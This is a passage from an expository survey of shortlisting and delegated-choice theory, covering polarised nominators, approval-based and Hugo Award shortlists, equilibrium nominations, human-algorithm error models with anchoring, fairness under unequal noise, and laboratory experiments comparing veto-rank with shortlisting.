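The second case follows from the blocs' opposite rankings. If somebody other than the chooser's favourite is about to win, one of the blocs must prefer the favourite to that person, and it can list the favourite because either bloc can put one name on the list. So a guaranteed place helps the minority only as far as the chooser shares its views. If her favourite in the example were a instead of e, a would win at every value of v.

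The chooser is therefore never worse off when polarised nominators have fewer votes each, make a longer list or split more evenly. A longer list helps her by weakening the majority's control over it and by giving her more people to pick from.

Barberà and Coelho use these outcomes to find the fairest rule, again assuming that the majority's ranking and the chooser's are random and independent. They compare the winner's average rank for the chooser with its average rank across all the nominators. The results below are for ten candidates and seven nominators, with ties broken in the majority's favour.

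| Size of majority | Fairest list length (k) | Votes per nominator (v) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | any |

When one nominator changes sides, the fairest list shrinks from six names to two. This effect is the basis for their claim that disagreement among nominators helps explain why real institutions use short lists.

This rule is "fairest" in how it treats the two stages, but it is very unfair among the nominators. With a majority of five, two names and one vote each, the winner's average rank is 3.7 for the chooser and 3.8 for the nominators. The nominators' figure combines an average of 1.5 for the majority with 9.5 for the minority.

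Barberà and Coelho work out only this standard for polarised nominators. Pareto efficiency can't distinguish between the rules, because any change of winner makes one bloc worse off. But their formulas can be used to compare this standard with the two others from the single-nominator case, the lowest sum of ranks and the highest product of gains over a lottery. With a majority of five out of seven, the best list length is no longer the same under all three standards.

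| Standard | k | v | Chooser's average rank | Majority's | Minority's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most equal ranks | 2 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Highest product of gains | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Lowest sum of ranks | 6 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Seven names with at least five votes each do as well as the second row on its standard, and nine names with at least six votes each do as well as the third on its own. In all three rows, the majority keeps the minority's candidate out only by winning ties. If ties went to the candidate the chooser prefers, she would get her favourite every time, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule as well as on k and v.

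### Other disagreements

When nominators disagree in less tidy ways, a longer list can harm the chooser. In an example from Barberà and Coelho, the chooser ranks four candidates a, b, c, d. One nominator ranks them a, d, c, b, and the other two rank them b, c, d, a. Each nominator has one vote.

With one name on the list, the pair get b, who is the chooser's second choice. With two names, they can't get b, because if both vote for b, the third nominator's vote puts a on the list and the chooser takes a, whom the pair like least. So one of them votes for c and the other for d. Candidates a, c and d then have one vote each, the tie-break happens to favour c and d, and the chooser gets c, her third choice, which is worse for her than the result with one name. With three names, she gets a.

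Reaching an equilibrium can also require strange votes. In another of their examples, eleven nominators with one vote each choose a list of three from five candidates. One nominator votes for a, the chooser's favourite, whom the other ten rank last or next to last. Seven of those ten want c and three want b, whom the chooser prefers to c.

There are two strong equilibria. In one, the three vote for *b*, the seven use some of their votes on *d* to keep *a* off the list, and the chooser picks *b*. In the other, the seven give *a* one vote, though they don't want *a* to win. *a* then has two votes, so if the three all vote for *b*, *a* takes the last place on the list on a tie-break and wins. The three therefore help fill the list with other candidates, and *c* wins. If both sides insist on their own favourite, *a* wins. The theory doesn't predict which side gives way.

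Sometimes there is no strong equilibrium. Suppose five nominators, with one vote each, choose four of six candidates for the list. Four nominators share the same ranking of the candidates, and the fifth has the opposite ranking. Only the chooser's top three candidates can win. She ranks them x, y, z, while the four nominators rank them y, z, x. Ties in the nominators' vote go to the candidate the chooser likes less.

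If the four vote for y and the three fillers, the fifth votes for z. Five candidates then have one vote each, the tie-break drops y, and z wins. If the four give y two votes to prevent this, they have only two votes left for fillers. The fifth then votes for x, who gets the fourth place and wins. Whenever x or z is winning, the four can switch to votes that would make y win, so somebody always has a reason to change. The polarised case avoids this problem because its ties are broken according to one participant's ranking, and these ties are not.

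Whatever the preferences, if the chooser's favourite candidate can win in a strong equilibrium, that candidate can still win in one when the nominators have fewer votes each or make a longer list, as long as the tie-break stays the same.

All of this assumes that the nominators know each other's rankings and can divide their votes exactly. In the eleven-person example, the seven have to split their votes 3–2–1–1 among four candidates. A small court might manage that, but a university with thousands of voters probably couldn't, and its majority might waste votes on candidates who already had enough to be listed.

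### Compromise candidates

Even nominators who vote honestly can produce a list that most of them would like to change. In *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* (2008), Barberà and Coelho examined six screening rules that institutions use. They called a rule stable if, whenever possible, it produces a list of the required length on which no one would lose a majority vote against a candidate left off. None of the six rules is stable when the nominators vote honestly.

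An example from Elkind and colleagues shows how this can happen, although they use it to make a different point. Four people must shortlist four of five equally expensive projects. Each person ranks a different project first (A, B, C or D), and all four rank E second. If each person has one vote, A, B, C and D go on the list and E gets no votes. Yet for each project on the list, three of the four people prefer E.

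A better list may well exist. If each person ranks the remaining projects alphabetically, the list {A, B, C, E} is safe, since D would lose a majority vote against every project on it.

Elkind and colleagues study what happens when two of the listed projects get funded. They use a standard of proportional representation called the core, under which a group of voters is entitled to a share of the places proportional to its size. A selection is outside the core if some group could use its share to get something that all its members prefer.

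With four people and four places on the list, each person is entitled to one place, so the only list in the core is {A, B, C, D}. When only two projects can be funded, any two people are together entitled to one of them. If A and B are funded, the third and fourth people can object, because they both prefer E to A and B. The same objection applies to every pair of projects that leaves out E. The list is representative, but it doesn't include E, so no representative pair can be chosen from it.

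Giving each nominator two votes would fix this, because E would get four votes and nobody else more than one. In the bloc example, the minority was surest of a place when each nominator had one vote, but here that rule keeps the compromise candidate off the list. Whoever sets v has to guess whether shutting out a minority or losing a compromise candidate is the more likely danger.

### Lists without a fixed length

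Another option is to let each nominator approve as many candidates as they like. In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly (2022) studied rules of this kind in which the votes also determine the length of the list. They require a rule to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. It may not list anyone with fewer approvals than someone it leaves out, and it must list either all or none of the candidates with the same number of approvals.

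Under these requirements, a rule determines only where to cut the ranking. In their example, ten voters give eight candidates 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals.

| Where the rule cuts the ranking | Names on the list |
| --- | --- |
| After the candidates tied for the highest score | 2 |
| Once the list holds more than half of all approvals | 3 |
| At the first drop of at least two approvals | 4 |
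| After everyone approved by more than half the voters | 5 |
| At the largest drop (the first one, if several are equal) | 5 |
| When the next two scores add up to less than the last one | 7 |

The advantage of a fixed threshold, such as half the voters, is that whether a candidate gets on the list depends only on that candidate's own approvals. Lackner and Maly prove that, given their basic requirements, thresholds are the only rules with this property. Under a threshold, a near copy of a popular candidate can't push anyone off the list, though it can when the number of places is fixed.

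The case for cutting at a gap in the scores is that voters make mistakes, so a candidate with 61 approvals may be no better than one with 60. It would be fair to treat candidates alike unless their scores differ by some minimum, which Lackner and Maly call ℓ. It also seems reasonable always to list a candidate everyone approves and never to list one nobody approves. No rule can meet all these conditions for n candidates unless there are more than (ℓ − 1)(n − 1) voters, because with fewer voters the scores could fall from unanimous approval to zero in steps smaller than ℓ. With 30 candidates and a minimum difference of five, at least 117 voters are needed.

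Lackner and Maly tested the rules in simulations with 100 voters and 30 candidates. Each voter approved a candidate with a probability equal to the candidate's quality. The researchers then added noise by moving these probabilities closer to one half. Only the rule that cuts the list at the first gap of five produced much longer lists as the noise increased, and these longer lists usually still contained the best candidate.

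In a second simulation, some voters were biased and were only half as likely to approve of about half the candidates, always including the best one. None of the rules produced longer lists as a result. The simplest rule worked best. It lists a set number of top candidates and adds more only if there is a tie for last place on the list. The gaps between scores within the list make no difference, so an underrated candidate only has to rank high enough to take the last place.

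They also applied the rules to 78 ballots from the Hugo Awards for science fiction. Thousands of fans each nominate up to five works per category, and a larger set of voters picks the winner from a list that usually has six works.

| Rule | Average length | Lists containing the actual winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top seven, plus ties | 7.2 | 78 of 78 |
| Same, but cut earlier at a gap of about 30% of voters | 7.1 | 78 of 78 |
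| Top six, plus ties | 6.1 | 77 of 78 |
| Same, but cut earlier at a gap of about 30% of voters | 6.0 | 77 of 78 |

Lackner and Maly still recommend combining a maximum length with a gap, but cutting at gaps saved only about one name in every seven or eight lists, and they found the best gap size by trying many on the same 78 ballots. The coverage figures also overstate how well every rule performs, because a work that the Hugo's own procedure had left out could not have won.

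Approval ballots are worse than a small v for a minority facing a bloc. Each member of a bloc can approve all of its candidates, so a coordinated majority always puts its own candidates above the minority's, however many it has. The minority then gets a place only if the cutoff is low enough. Lackner and Maly accept this because they want the list to contain the most widely approved candidates, and they point out that their requirements rule out proportional representation.

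The Hugo Awards changed their nomination rules after organised groups of voters tried to take over the shortlist. The current procedure, E Pluribus Hugo, gives each voter one point, divided equally among the works they nominated. Each round compares the two works with the fewest points and eliminates the one with fewer nominations. Its points go to the remaining choices of the voters who nominated it, and the process continues until six works are left.

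Suppose that, of the five nominators from the start of the section, the bloc of three approves a, b and c, the other two approve only e, and the list has three names. If only approvals count, a, b and c take every place, with three approvals each to e's two. Under the Hugo procedure, the bloc's support is split among its three candidates, so a, b and c have one point each and e has two. The procedure eliminates d, who has no points, and then one of the bloc's candidates, so e gets a place.

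### Nominators with their own slates

So far the nominators have shared one list, but in many elections each party fills one place on the list by itself. Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections*, imagine a computer science department electing a new head. Each of its three research groups nominates one person to avoid splitting its vote, and the nominee with the most votes wins. Each group cares only about whether its own nominee wins.

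A contest between two parties may have no equilibrium in which each party settles on one person, even when each has only two possible nominees. In one example, party A can name a1 or a2, and party B can name b1 or b2. The first voter ranks them a1, b1, a2, b2, the second ranks them b1, a2, b2, a1, and the third ranks them a2, b2, a1, b1.

| | B names b1 | B names b2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A names a1 | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 |
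| A names a2 | B wins 2–1 | A wins 3–0 |

Whoever is losing can win by changing its nominee, so each party wants to announce last.

With up to three parties, stable nominations always exist if all voters see the candidates in the same order from left to right and each party occupies its own stretch of that line. The party on the left can then name its rightmost member and the party on the right its leftmost, and neither can gain a vote by naming anyone else. A middle party names a member who can win against those two, if it has one. With four parties this can fail, because the two middle parties may keep changing their nominees in response to each other, as A and B do.

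The second condition also affects how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Faliszewski and colleagues give a fast method for finding one when the parties occupy separate stretches of the line, even if voters disagree about the order of candidates within a party. If the parties' candidates are mixed along the line, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows.

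This kind of competition pulls the outer parties towards the centre, which many voters would welcome. But it only gives a party a reason to choose a nominee who can win. If either of two people would win, the party can name the one its voters like less.

Rivalry between nominators can help the chooser more when she can't see the pool. Kleinberg and Kleinberg recommend that she set a threshold when there is a single nominator, but to set it she has to know how likely good candidates are. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, point out that without this knowledge, no procedure with a single nominator can guarantee her any fixed share of the best candidate's value.

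Several nominators can make up for what the chooser doesn't know. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, give each nominator his own candidates, some of which he privately proposes to the chooser. Only the nominator whose candidate she picks gains anything. They show that she can be sure of a fixed share of the best value without knowing how the candidates' values are distributed, provided the nominators are alike and know one another's candidates. They also find that she does better with two or more nominators than with one.

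To see why, suppose two nominators hold two candidates each, and each knows what the other holds. Every candidate's value to the chooser is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both nominators' preferences are the opposite of hers. The chooser takes the better of the two candidates they bring.

In two cases out of three, the best and second-best candidates belong to different nominators. The nominator who has the best candidate must nominate it, because his rival could beat anything else he has. That candidate is worth 80 on average. In the remaining cases, one nominator has both and nominates the second-best, which is worth 60 on average and still beats whatever his rival has. Across all cases, the chooser gets a candidate worth 73 on average.

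| Who holds the four candidates | Chooser's rule | Her average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She sees them all | Takes the best | 80 |
| One nominator | Accepts anything | 20 |
| One nominator | Accepts only above the best threshold (about 60) | 65 |
| Two competing nominators | Takes the better offer | 73 |

The chooser therefore does better with two rival nominators than with one nominator and the best possible threshold, and she doesn't have to refuse anyone or make a threat she would rather not carry out.

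Hajiaghayi and Shin stress that the result depends on the details of the contest. If one nominator has only poor candidates, the other has only a poor offer to beat and can hold back his good candidates. If the nominators don't know what their rivals hold, each must guess how good his offer needs to be. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) have since improved the guarantees for that case. Nominators who work on the same problem may also have related tastes, an objection that *ALIGN* (2026) raises for language models that each submit an answer to the same question.

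Above all, the nominators must compete. If the two in the example agreed to act as a bloc, one could nominate the worst of the four candidates while the other nominated nobody. The chooser would again end up with 20 unless she had a threshold ready.

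## When both stages seek the best candidate but make mistakes

Now suppose that the nominator and the chooser agree exactly on what makes a candidate good, like the algorithm and the doctor in Donahue and colleagues' example. Neither has any reason to outwit the other, but both sometimes make mistakes. Their shared goal is to select the best candidate as often as possible.

Donahue and colleagues show that a second party who is no better than the first can still improve the final choice if the two make their mistakes independently. In their model, each has an imperfect ranking of all the candidates, and the doctor picks the shortlisted candidate she ranks highest.

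### The Mallows model

The size of the gain depends on how likely each mistake is. Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. A ranking that puts d pairs of candidates in the wrong order has a probability proportional to e^(−φd), where φ is the accuracy of whoever makes the ranking. Each extra misordered pair divides the probability by e^φ. At φ = 0 all rankings are equally likely, and as φ grows the correct ranking becomes almost certain.

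Take three candidates a, b and c, from best to worst, and let both parties have an accuracy of 1. Each extra error then makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. (The figures in this example are plain arithmetic from the definition, not results that Donahue and colleagues report.)

| Ranking | Pairwise errors | Weight | Probability | Top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 0 | 1.000 | 48.6% | {a, b} |
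| a, c, b | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% | {a, c} |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% | {a, b} |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% | {b, c} |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% | {a, c} |
| c, b, a | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% | {b, c} |

The weights add up to 2.056, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the probability of that ranking. Either party alone picks a when its ranking is one of the first two, which happens 66.5% of the time. A shortlist of two leaves a out only when the nominator ranks it last, so the shortlist's coverage is 91.0%.

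The chooser's chance of picking a depends on who else is on the list. She ranks a above b 73.1% of the time and above c 84.4% of the time.

| List | How often the nominator makes it | How often the chooser then picks a | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| {a, c} | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| {b, c} | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 69.3% |

Together they find the best candidate 69.3% of the time, which is 2.8 percentage points better than either manages alone.

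### Rescues and spoiled choices

The nominator and the chooser can select the best candidate together even when neither would alone. Suppose a is the best candidate, the nominator ranks the candidates c, a, b, and the chooser ranks them b, a, c. Alone, he would pick c and she would pick b. But his shortlist {a, c} leaves out b, the only candidate she prefers to a, so she picks a.

In a rescue, the nominator alone would have been wrong, but the pair is right. In a spoiled choice, the nominator alone would have been right, but the chooser takes someone else from the shortlist. The pair is right more often than the nominator alone if rescues are more common than spoiled choices. In the example, rescues happen 18.6% of the time and spoiled choices 15.9%.

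Donahue and colleagues compare the two by matching each rescue with a spoiled choice. In both parties' rankings, they swap the best candidate with the nominator's top candidate. Here the nominator's ranking becomes a, c, b and the chooser's becomes b, c, a. The nominator now correctly ranks a first, but the chooser spoils his choice by taking c. This swap pairs every rescue with exactly one spoiled choice, regardless of how likely each is.

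With a list of two, a rescue requires the nominator to have put a in second place. The swap moves a up one place in his ranking and removes exactly one error, so his ranking in the spoiled choice is e^φ times as likely as his ranking in the rescue. In the chooser's ranking, the swap moves a down at least one place and adds at least one error, so her ranking in the spoiled choice is less likely than her ranking in the rescue by a factor of at least e^φ. If the two are equally accurate, the spoiled choice is therefore at most as likely as the rescue.

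Some pairs don't cancel. If the nominator ranks the candidates c, a, b and the chooser ranks them correctly, the swap removes one of his errors and gives her three, so the rescue is 7.4 times as likely as the spoiled choice it matches. With three or more candidates, two equally accurate parties therefore always do better with a list of two than either would alone.

In the example, most rescues and spoiled choices cancel out. When the list is {a, b}, each happens 13.1% of the time. The whole gain comes from the list {a, c}, where rescues happen 5.6% of the time and spoiled choices 2.8%. There the nominator has paired a with a weak rival, and the chooser rarely gets that comparison wrong.

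Donahue and colleagues prove this result only for lists of two. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to every length between one name and the full pool. The same arithmetic for four candidates, again with an accuracy of 1, shows how the gain depends on the list's length.

| k | Coverage | Chooser picks the best, if listed | Best candidate wins |
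| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.4% | 100% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 77.6% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

Going from two names to three raises coverage by almost nine points, but the chooser loses more than that by having another candidate to confuse with the best one. (Language models also often have a right answer on the list and fail to choose it.)

Donahue and colleagues also find this pattern outside the Mallows model, in simulations of the random utility model, where each party sees every candidate's true value plus random noise.

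### A better chooser adds more than a better nominator

If one party is more accurate than the other, it matters whether it nominates the shortlist or makes the final choice. The next table again uses three candidates and a shortlist of two. The parties have accuracies of 1, 1.2 or 2, and the table shows each accuracy as how often a party would pick the best candidate alone.

| Nominator alone | Chooser alone | Coverage | Together |
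| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 69.3% |
| 66.5% | 71.8% | 91.0% | 72.8% |
| 71.8% | 66.5% | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| 66.5% | 86.7% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| 86.7% | 66.5% | 98.4% | 73.3% |

When the gap between the two parties is small, the better one gains a point by choosing from the other's list but loses a point by making a list for the other to choose from. When the gap is large, the better party does better alone than in either role.

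For three candidates and a list of two, Donahue and colleagues prove that the nominator and chooser always do better together when the more accurate of them makes the final choice. The printed lemma reverses these roles, but its proof and the surrounding discussion agree with the table. They also prove that, however accurate a chooser is, some slightly less accurate nominator would improve her results.

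A chooser can gain from a much wider range of less accurate partners than a nominator can. If the nominator is right 66.5% of the time, a chooser can be right up to 74.5% of the time on her own and still gain from his list. If the chooser is the one who is right 66.5% of the time, the nominator gains only if he is right less than 70.4% of the time on his own. The range was also wider for the chooser in the random utility simulations, which had ten candidates.

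Donahue and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. A fairly good nominator already shortlists the best candidate most of the time, so improving the nominator can't raise that rate much. Improving the chooser helps more directly, because the best candidate is then chosen more often when shortlisted.

Another reason is that an accurate nominator lists the second-best candidate beside the best, and the chooser finds these two hardest to tell apart. In the example, a perfect nominator would always list {a, b}, and a chooser with an accuracy of 1 would then pick a 73.1% of the time, slightly less than the 73.3% she gets with the imperfect nominator in the last row. The formula in Donahue and colleagues' proof gives this small fall when the nominator is very accurate, although they describe the pair's accuracy as always rising with the accuracy of both parties.

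So if an expert and a less able colleague must both take part, under the model it is better for the expert to make the final choice. Whether the colleague should take part depends on how much their abilities differ.

### When filler helps the chooser

A perfect ranking may not produce the best shortlist for a chooser who makes mistakes. Song and colleagues conclude that when only the best candidate has any value to the chooser, the nominator should aim to rank that candidate first and then the others in reverse, from worst to second best.

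In the three-candidate example, this means aiming for the order a, c, b. If the nominator still has an accuracy of 1, but his errors scatter around this order instead of the true one, the pair finds candidate a 74.0% of the time instead of 69.3%. Listing weak candidates helps the chooser here because she is unlikely to mistake them for the best, whereas a self-interested nominator lists them to take away her alternatives.

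The trick has a drawback when she doesn't pick a, because b is then less likely to be available. If c is worth nothing to her and b is worth more than about 42% of what a is worth, she gets more on average from a nominator who aims for the true order.

Song and colleagues give more general conditions. Reversing two candidates can help when another candidate is worth much more than either, the chooser is reasonably accurate and the two are far apart in her ranking. It hurts when both are nearly as good as the best or when she is very inaccurate. Reversing candidates is therefore more useful for finding the one correct diagnosis than for choosing one of several good restaurants.

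### Anchoring

Everything so far assumes that the chooser's ranking is independent of the nominator's. If she sees the order in which he ranked the candidates, it may influence her own judgement. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. They replace the number of errors d in the Mallows model with

(1 − w) × (pairs out of order compared with the truth) + w × (pairs out of order compared with the nominator's ranking).

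At w = 0 the chooser is independent. At w = 1 she treats the nominator's ranking as the truth and departs from it only when she makes random errors. The results below are calculated for three candidates, a shortlist of two and an accuracy of 1.

| Weight on the nominator's order (w) | Best candidate wins |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

In this example, a weight of one quarter is enough to make the pair do slightly worse than either party alone. With full anchoring, the pair does 11 points worse than the nominator alone.

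Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring makes the pair worse than the nominator alone for every shortlist longer than one candidate and shorter than n, at any level of accuracy. A fully anchored chooser has no information that the nominator lacks. She usually takes his first choice, and her departures from it are random, which makes them more likely to lose the best candidate than to find it.

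The proof uses the same swap as before. Exchanging the best candidate with the nominator's first choice always removes errors from the nominator's ranking, so his ranking in the spoiled choice is more likely than his ranking in the rescue. Earlier, the chooser's ranking offset this difference. Now her errors are departures from his ranking, and swapping the two candidates in both rankings only relabels them, so the number of her errors stays the same. Each spoiled choice is therefore more likely than the rescue it matches.

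Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five candidates. The human and algorithm together did better than either alone when anchoring was fairly weak or the shortlist was fairly short. With stronger anchoring, the best shortlist could be a single name, which leaves the decision to the algorithm.

A natural precaution is to show the chooser the list in random order, or to have her rank the candidates before she sees it. Either would protect her independence if the order itself is what sways her. Trials with machine-made lists are needed to measure how much the order sways real people.

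### Groups measured with unequal noise

A nominator may also judge some candidates less precisely than others. For instance, an admissions officer may know how to read grades from local schools but not from foreign ones. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies two groups whose true quality has the same distribution. The nominator's scores are right on average for both groups but noisier for one, and he doesn't know this. The chooser then sees the true quality of everyone on the list and takes the best, so mistakes occur only in the first stage.

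In their main example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 in one group, which makes up 40% of the pool, and 0.2 in the other. A score three points above average in the noisy group predicts a candidate only 0.3 points better than average, because most of the variation in that group's scores is noise. A score one point above average in the other group predicts a candidate 0.96 points better than average.

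A nominator who ignores groups compares these scores directly. If he lists the top 10% of the pool, he lists about 23% of the noisy group and about 1% of the other. If he lists more than half the pool, the noisy group gets less than its share of places, since noise also produces most of the very low scores.

Emelianov and colleagues examine the remedy of shortlisting the same percentage of each group. They prove that with only one stage, this always raises the average quality of those selected, unless exactly half the pool is selected, when it makes no difference. The nominator can do this without knowing which group's scores are noisier.

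With two stages, equal percentages are sure to help when the shortlist is not much longer than the number of final places, or when it includes more than half the pool. When the shortlist's length is between these, equal percentages can do harm. In the example, the chooser selects 10% of the pool.

| Share of the pool listed | Effect of equal percentages on final quality |
| --- | --- |
| 10% to about 20% | Higher, by up to 40% |
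| About 20% to 50% | Lower, by no more than 2% |
| More than 50% | Slightly higher |

(These percentages depend on the scale. Emelianov and colleagues set average quality at 1, and a higher average would make the same improvement look smaller.)

The harm in the middle probably arises because the chooser corrects the nominator's mistakes. A listed candidate who turns out to be poor does not hurt her, because she can discard him. The nominator already knows which candidates in the precisely measured group are merely good, and they have little chance of a final place. A candidate whose quality is uncertain might turn out to be excellent, so he is more useful to list than one known to be merely good.

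A milder rule, under which each group's percentage must be at least four fifths of the other's, has smaller effects in both directions. If the nominator knew how noisy each group's scores were, he could do better than with either rule.

The theory assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the pool is very large. Simulations with other distributions and simulations with as few as 20 candidates gave broadly similar results. Emelianov and colleagues also used the results of 384,977 students in a 2009 Indian entrance exam, treating each student's mark as true quality and adding artificial noise to produce the nominator's scores. When 2% of students were finally selected and the women's scores were much noisier than the men's, taking equal percentages of men and women raised the quality of the selection by up to 20%.

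When the noise was similar for both sexes and there was only one stage, a small selection with equal percentages was about 2% worse, because more of the men had very high marks. The exam data therefore show that the result can hold even when the groups differ in true quality. But the researchers added the noise themselves, so the data can't show how common unequal noise is.

### What the models leave out

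In these models the nominator wants the best candidate to win, or at least isn't trying to get someone else chosen. A nominator might pair a strong candidate with a weak one to protect the chooser from her own errors or to deny her a real choice, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

Even a well-meaning nominator may have to serve choosers with different tastes. Song and colleagues tested this using about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They offered everyone the same three of five kinds and added simulated errors to the choices. Once people's accuracy passed a certain level, a smaller share of them did better with the short menu than with all five. An accurate chooser needs less help and loses more if her favourite isn't on the menu.

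The models also assume that inspecting 50 candidates takes the chooser no more effort than inspecting two, and that she judges each one just as carefully. If reading takes time, or if she grows careless as the list gets longer, the best list will be shorter than the one that maximizes accuracy in the models.

Shared errors are a more basic problem, because the gain in the first example depends on the two stages making independent mistakes. If the chooser always ranked the candidates exactly as the nominator did, she would take his first choice, and the pair would be right 66.5% of the time. Two language models may rank candidates more alike than two people with different training would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models' errors are strongly correlated.

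*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models hiring in which an algorithm screens applicants, a manager chooses among those who pass, and the two can share errors. The paper holds the accuracy of both fixed and varies how closely the algorithm's and manager's scores agree. When the scores agree more closely, the average quality of the people hired is lower, because the manager's judgement adds less new information.

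Agreement between the two stages also weakens rules that require equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. If most applicants are men, the algorithm has to set a lower bar for women, and a manager who scores people similarly will then tend to pass over the women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis found this pattern in simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. They propose an algorithm that selects applicants the manager would probably overlook but who are still competitive by her criteria. In the simulations, it increased women's share of hires with little loss of quality.

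## Experiments in which people nominate or choose

In the game-theoretic results, the nominator works out what the chooser will pick from every possible list. In the models of error, the chooser's mistakes are random and independent of the nominator's. Experiments with people show how far each of these assumptions is true.

### Shortlisting against veto-rank in the laboratory

In 2014 de Clippel and colleagues published a laboratory experiment comparing veto-rank with the shortlisting procedure that their theorem singles out for choosing an arbitrator.

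The players were 158 undergraduates at New York University, of whom 70 used veto-rank and 88 used shortlisting. Each student played 40 rounds, with a partner drawn at random each round. In each round the pair had to settle on one of five options, a to e. A player earned $1.00 if the outcome was his or her first choice, $0.75 for the second, $0.50 for the third, $0.25 for the fourth and nothing for the last. The students kept their earnings and received another $10 for turning up.

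Under veto-rank, each player simultaneously struck out two options and ranked the other three. Under shortlisting, one player listed three options and the other picked the winner from them.

The rankings changed every ten rounds, so each student played with four pairs of rankings.

| Pair of rankings | Party 1 | Party 2 | Efficient outcomes | Outcomes at or above both medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
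| Opposite | a b c d e | e d c b a | all | c |
| Contested top | a b c d e | b a c d e | a, b | a, b, c |
| Compromise | a b c d e | c b a d e | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Lopsided | a b c d e | e c a b d | a, c, e | a, c |

De Clippel and colleagues applied the two tests in the last two columns to every outcome. The next table shows how often outcomes failed them.

| Pair of rankings | Inefficient, veto-rank | Inefficient, shortlisting | Below a median, veto-rank | Below a median, shortlisting |
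| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite | 0% | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| Contested top | 9% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Compromise | 12% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Lopsided | 19% | 7% | 21% | 10% |

If the students had played at random, between 40% and 80% of outcomes would have failed at least one test, so both procedures did far better than chance. Shortlisting did significantly better than veto-rank with every pair of rankings except Compromise (p = 0.567).

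Veto-rank works well when both players are honest, but most players weren't. The share who struck out their two worst options and ranked the rest truthfully was 50% with Opposite rankings, 43% with Contested top, 31% with Compromise and 26% with Lopsided. Many of the others chose what would have been the best reply to an honest partner.

The Lopsided rankings show how this goes wrong. If both parties are honest, option a wins. Party 2 can do better by striking out a and b, because c then wins if Party 1 is honest. But if Party 1 has tried to protect a by striking out c and e, only d is left, which is worth 25 cents to Party 1 and nothing to Party 2.

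Outcomes under veto-rank didn't improve with practice. Some students met the Lopsided rankings in their first ten rounds and others in their last ten. Under veto-rank, 19% of the early outcomes and 24% of the late ones fell below at least one player's median. Under shortlisting, the figures were 16% and 6%. A shortlister who understands the game better makes a better list, but a veto-rank player still has to guess what the other is doing at the same moment.

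With Opposite rankings, though, practice reduced failures more under veto-rank, from 41% in early rounds to 11% in late ones, than under shortlisting, where they fell from 21% to 13%. Four students caused 20 of the 24 late failures under shortlisting by repeatedly making choices that cost them money in both roles. De Clippel and colleagues suggest that these four either misunderstood the rankings or were very generous.

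Shortlisting raised a pair's joint earnings by only 3 to 5 cents a round, or 2% to 3%. These figures exclude the Opposite rankings, where the two players' earnings always add up to a dollar.

### Retaliation against greedy lists

With the Contested top rankings, nearly everyone played as backward induction predicts. The nominator listed his favourite with two options the chooser liked less, and she picked his favourite.

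Party 1 should use the same trick with the Compromise rankings. Party 1 can list a, d and e, from which Party 2 should pick a and earn 50 cents. Some choosers picked d or e instead, and De Clippel and colleagues found that these choices produced all but one of the inefficient outcomes with these rankings. A chooser who picked d lost 25 cents and cost the nominator 75 cents.

Under backward induction, this kind of threat is not credible, because a chooser who cares only about the outcome would never carry it out. These choosers carried it out even though their partners changed every round, so they were unlikely to benefit from any effect on a partner's later behavior.

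De Clippel and colleagues attribute this to the nominator's apparent intentions. With the Compromise rankings he could have offered b, which both players rank second, so leaving b off the list looks greedy. With the Contested top rankings there is no such compromise, and he can only offer his own favourite or hers. They cite an experiment by Falk and others (2003), in which one player proposed how to split a sum of money and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. Responders refused an 80/20 split 44% of the time when the proposer could have offered half, but only 18% of the time when he had no other option.

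Intentions may not be the whole explanation. A chooser who accepts the greedy list gets 75 cents with the Contested top rankings but only 50 with Compromise. Picking d in protest costs her 50 cents with Contested top and 25 with Compromise. Retaliation was common with Compromise, where it was cheaper and the outcome was more unequal.

With the Compromise rankings, 42% of nominators gave up some of their advantage by putting b on the list. De Clippel and colleagues read this as a sign that these nominators expected retaliation, though some may simply have thought b fair. If the other 58% all made the greedy list, about one such list in five met with retaliation, and making one still earned a nominator 81 to 86 cents on average, compared with the 75 cents normally earned by listing b.

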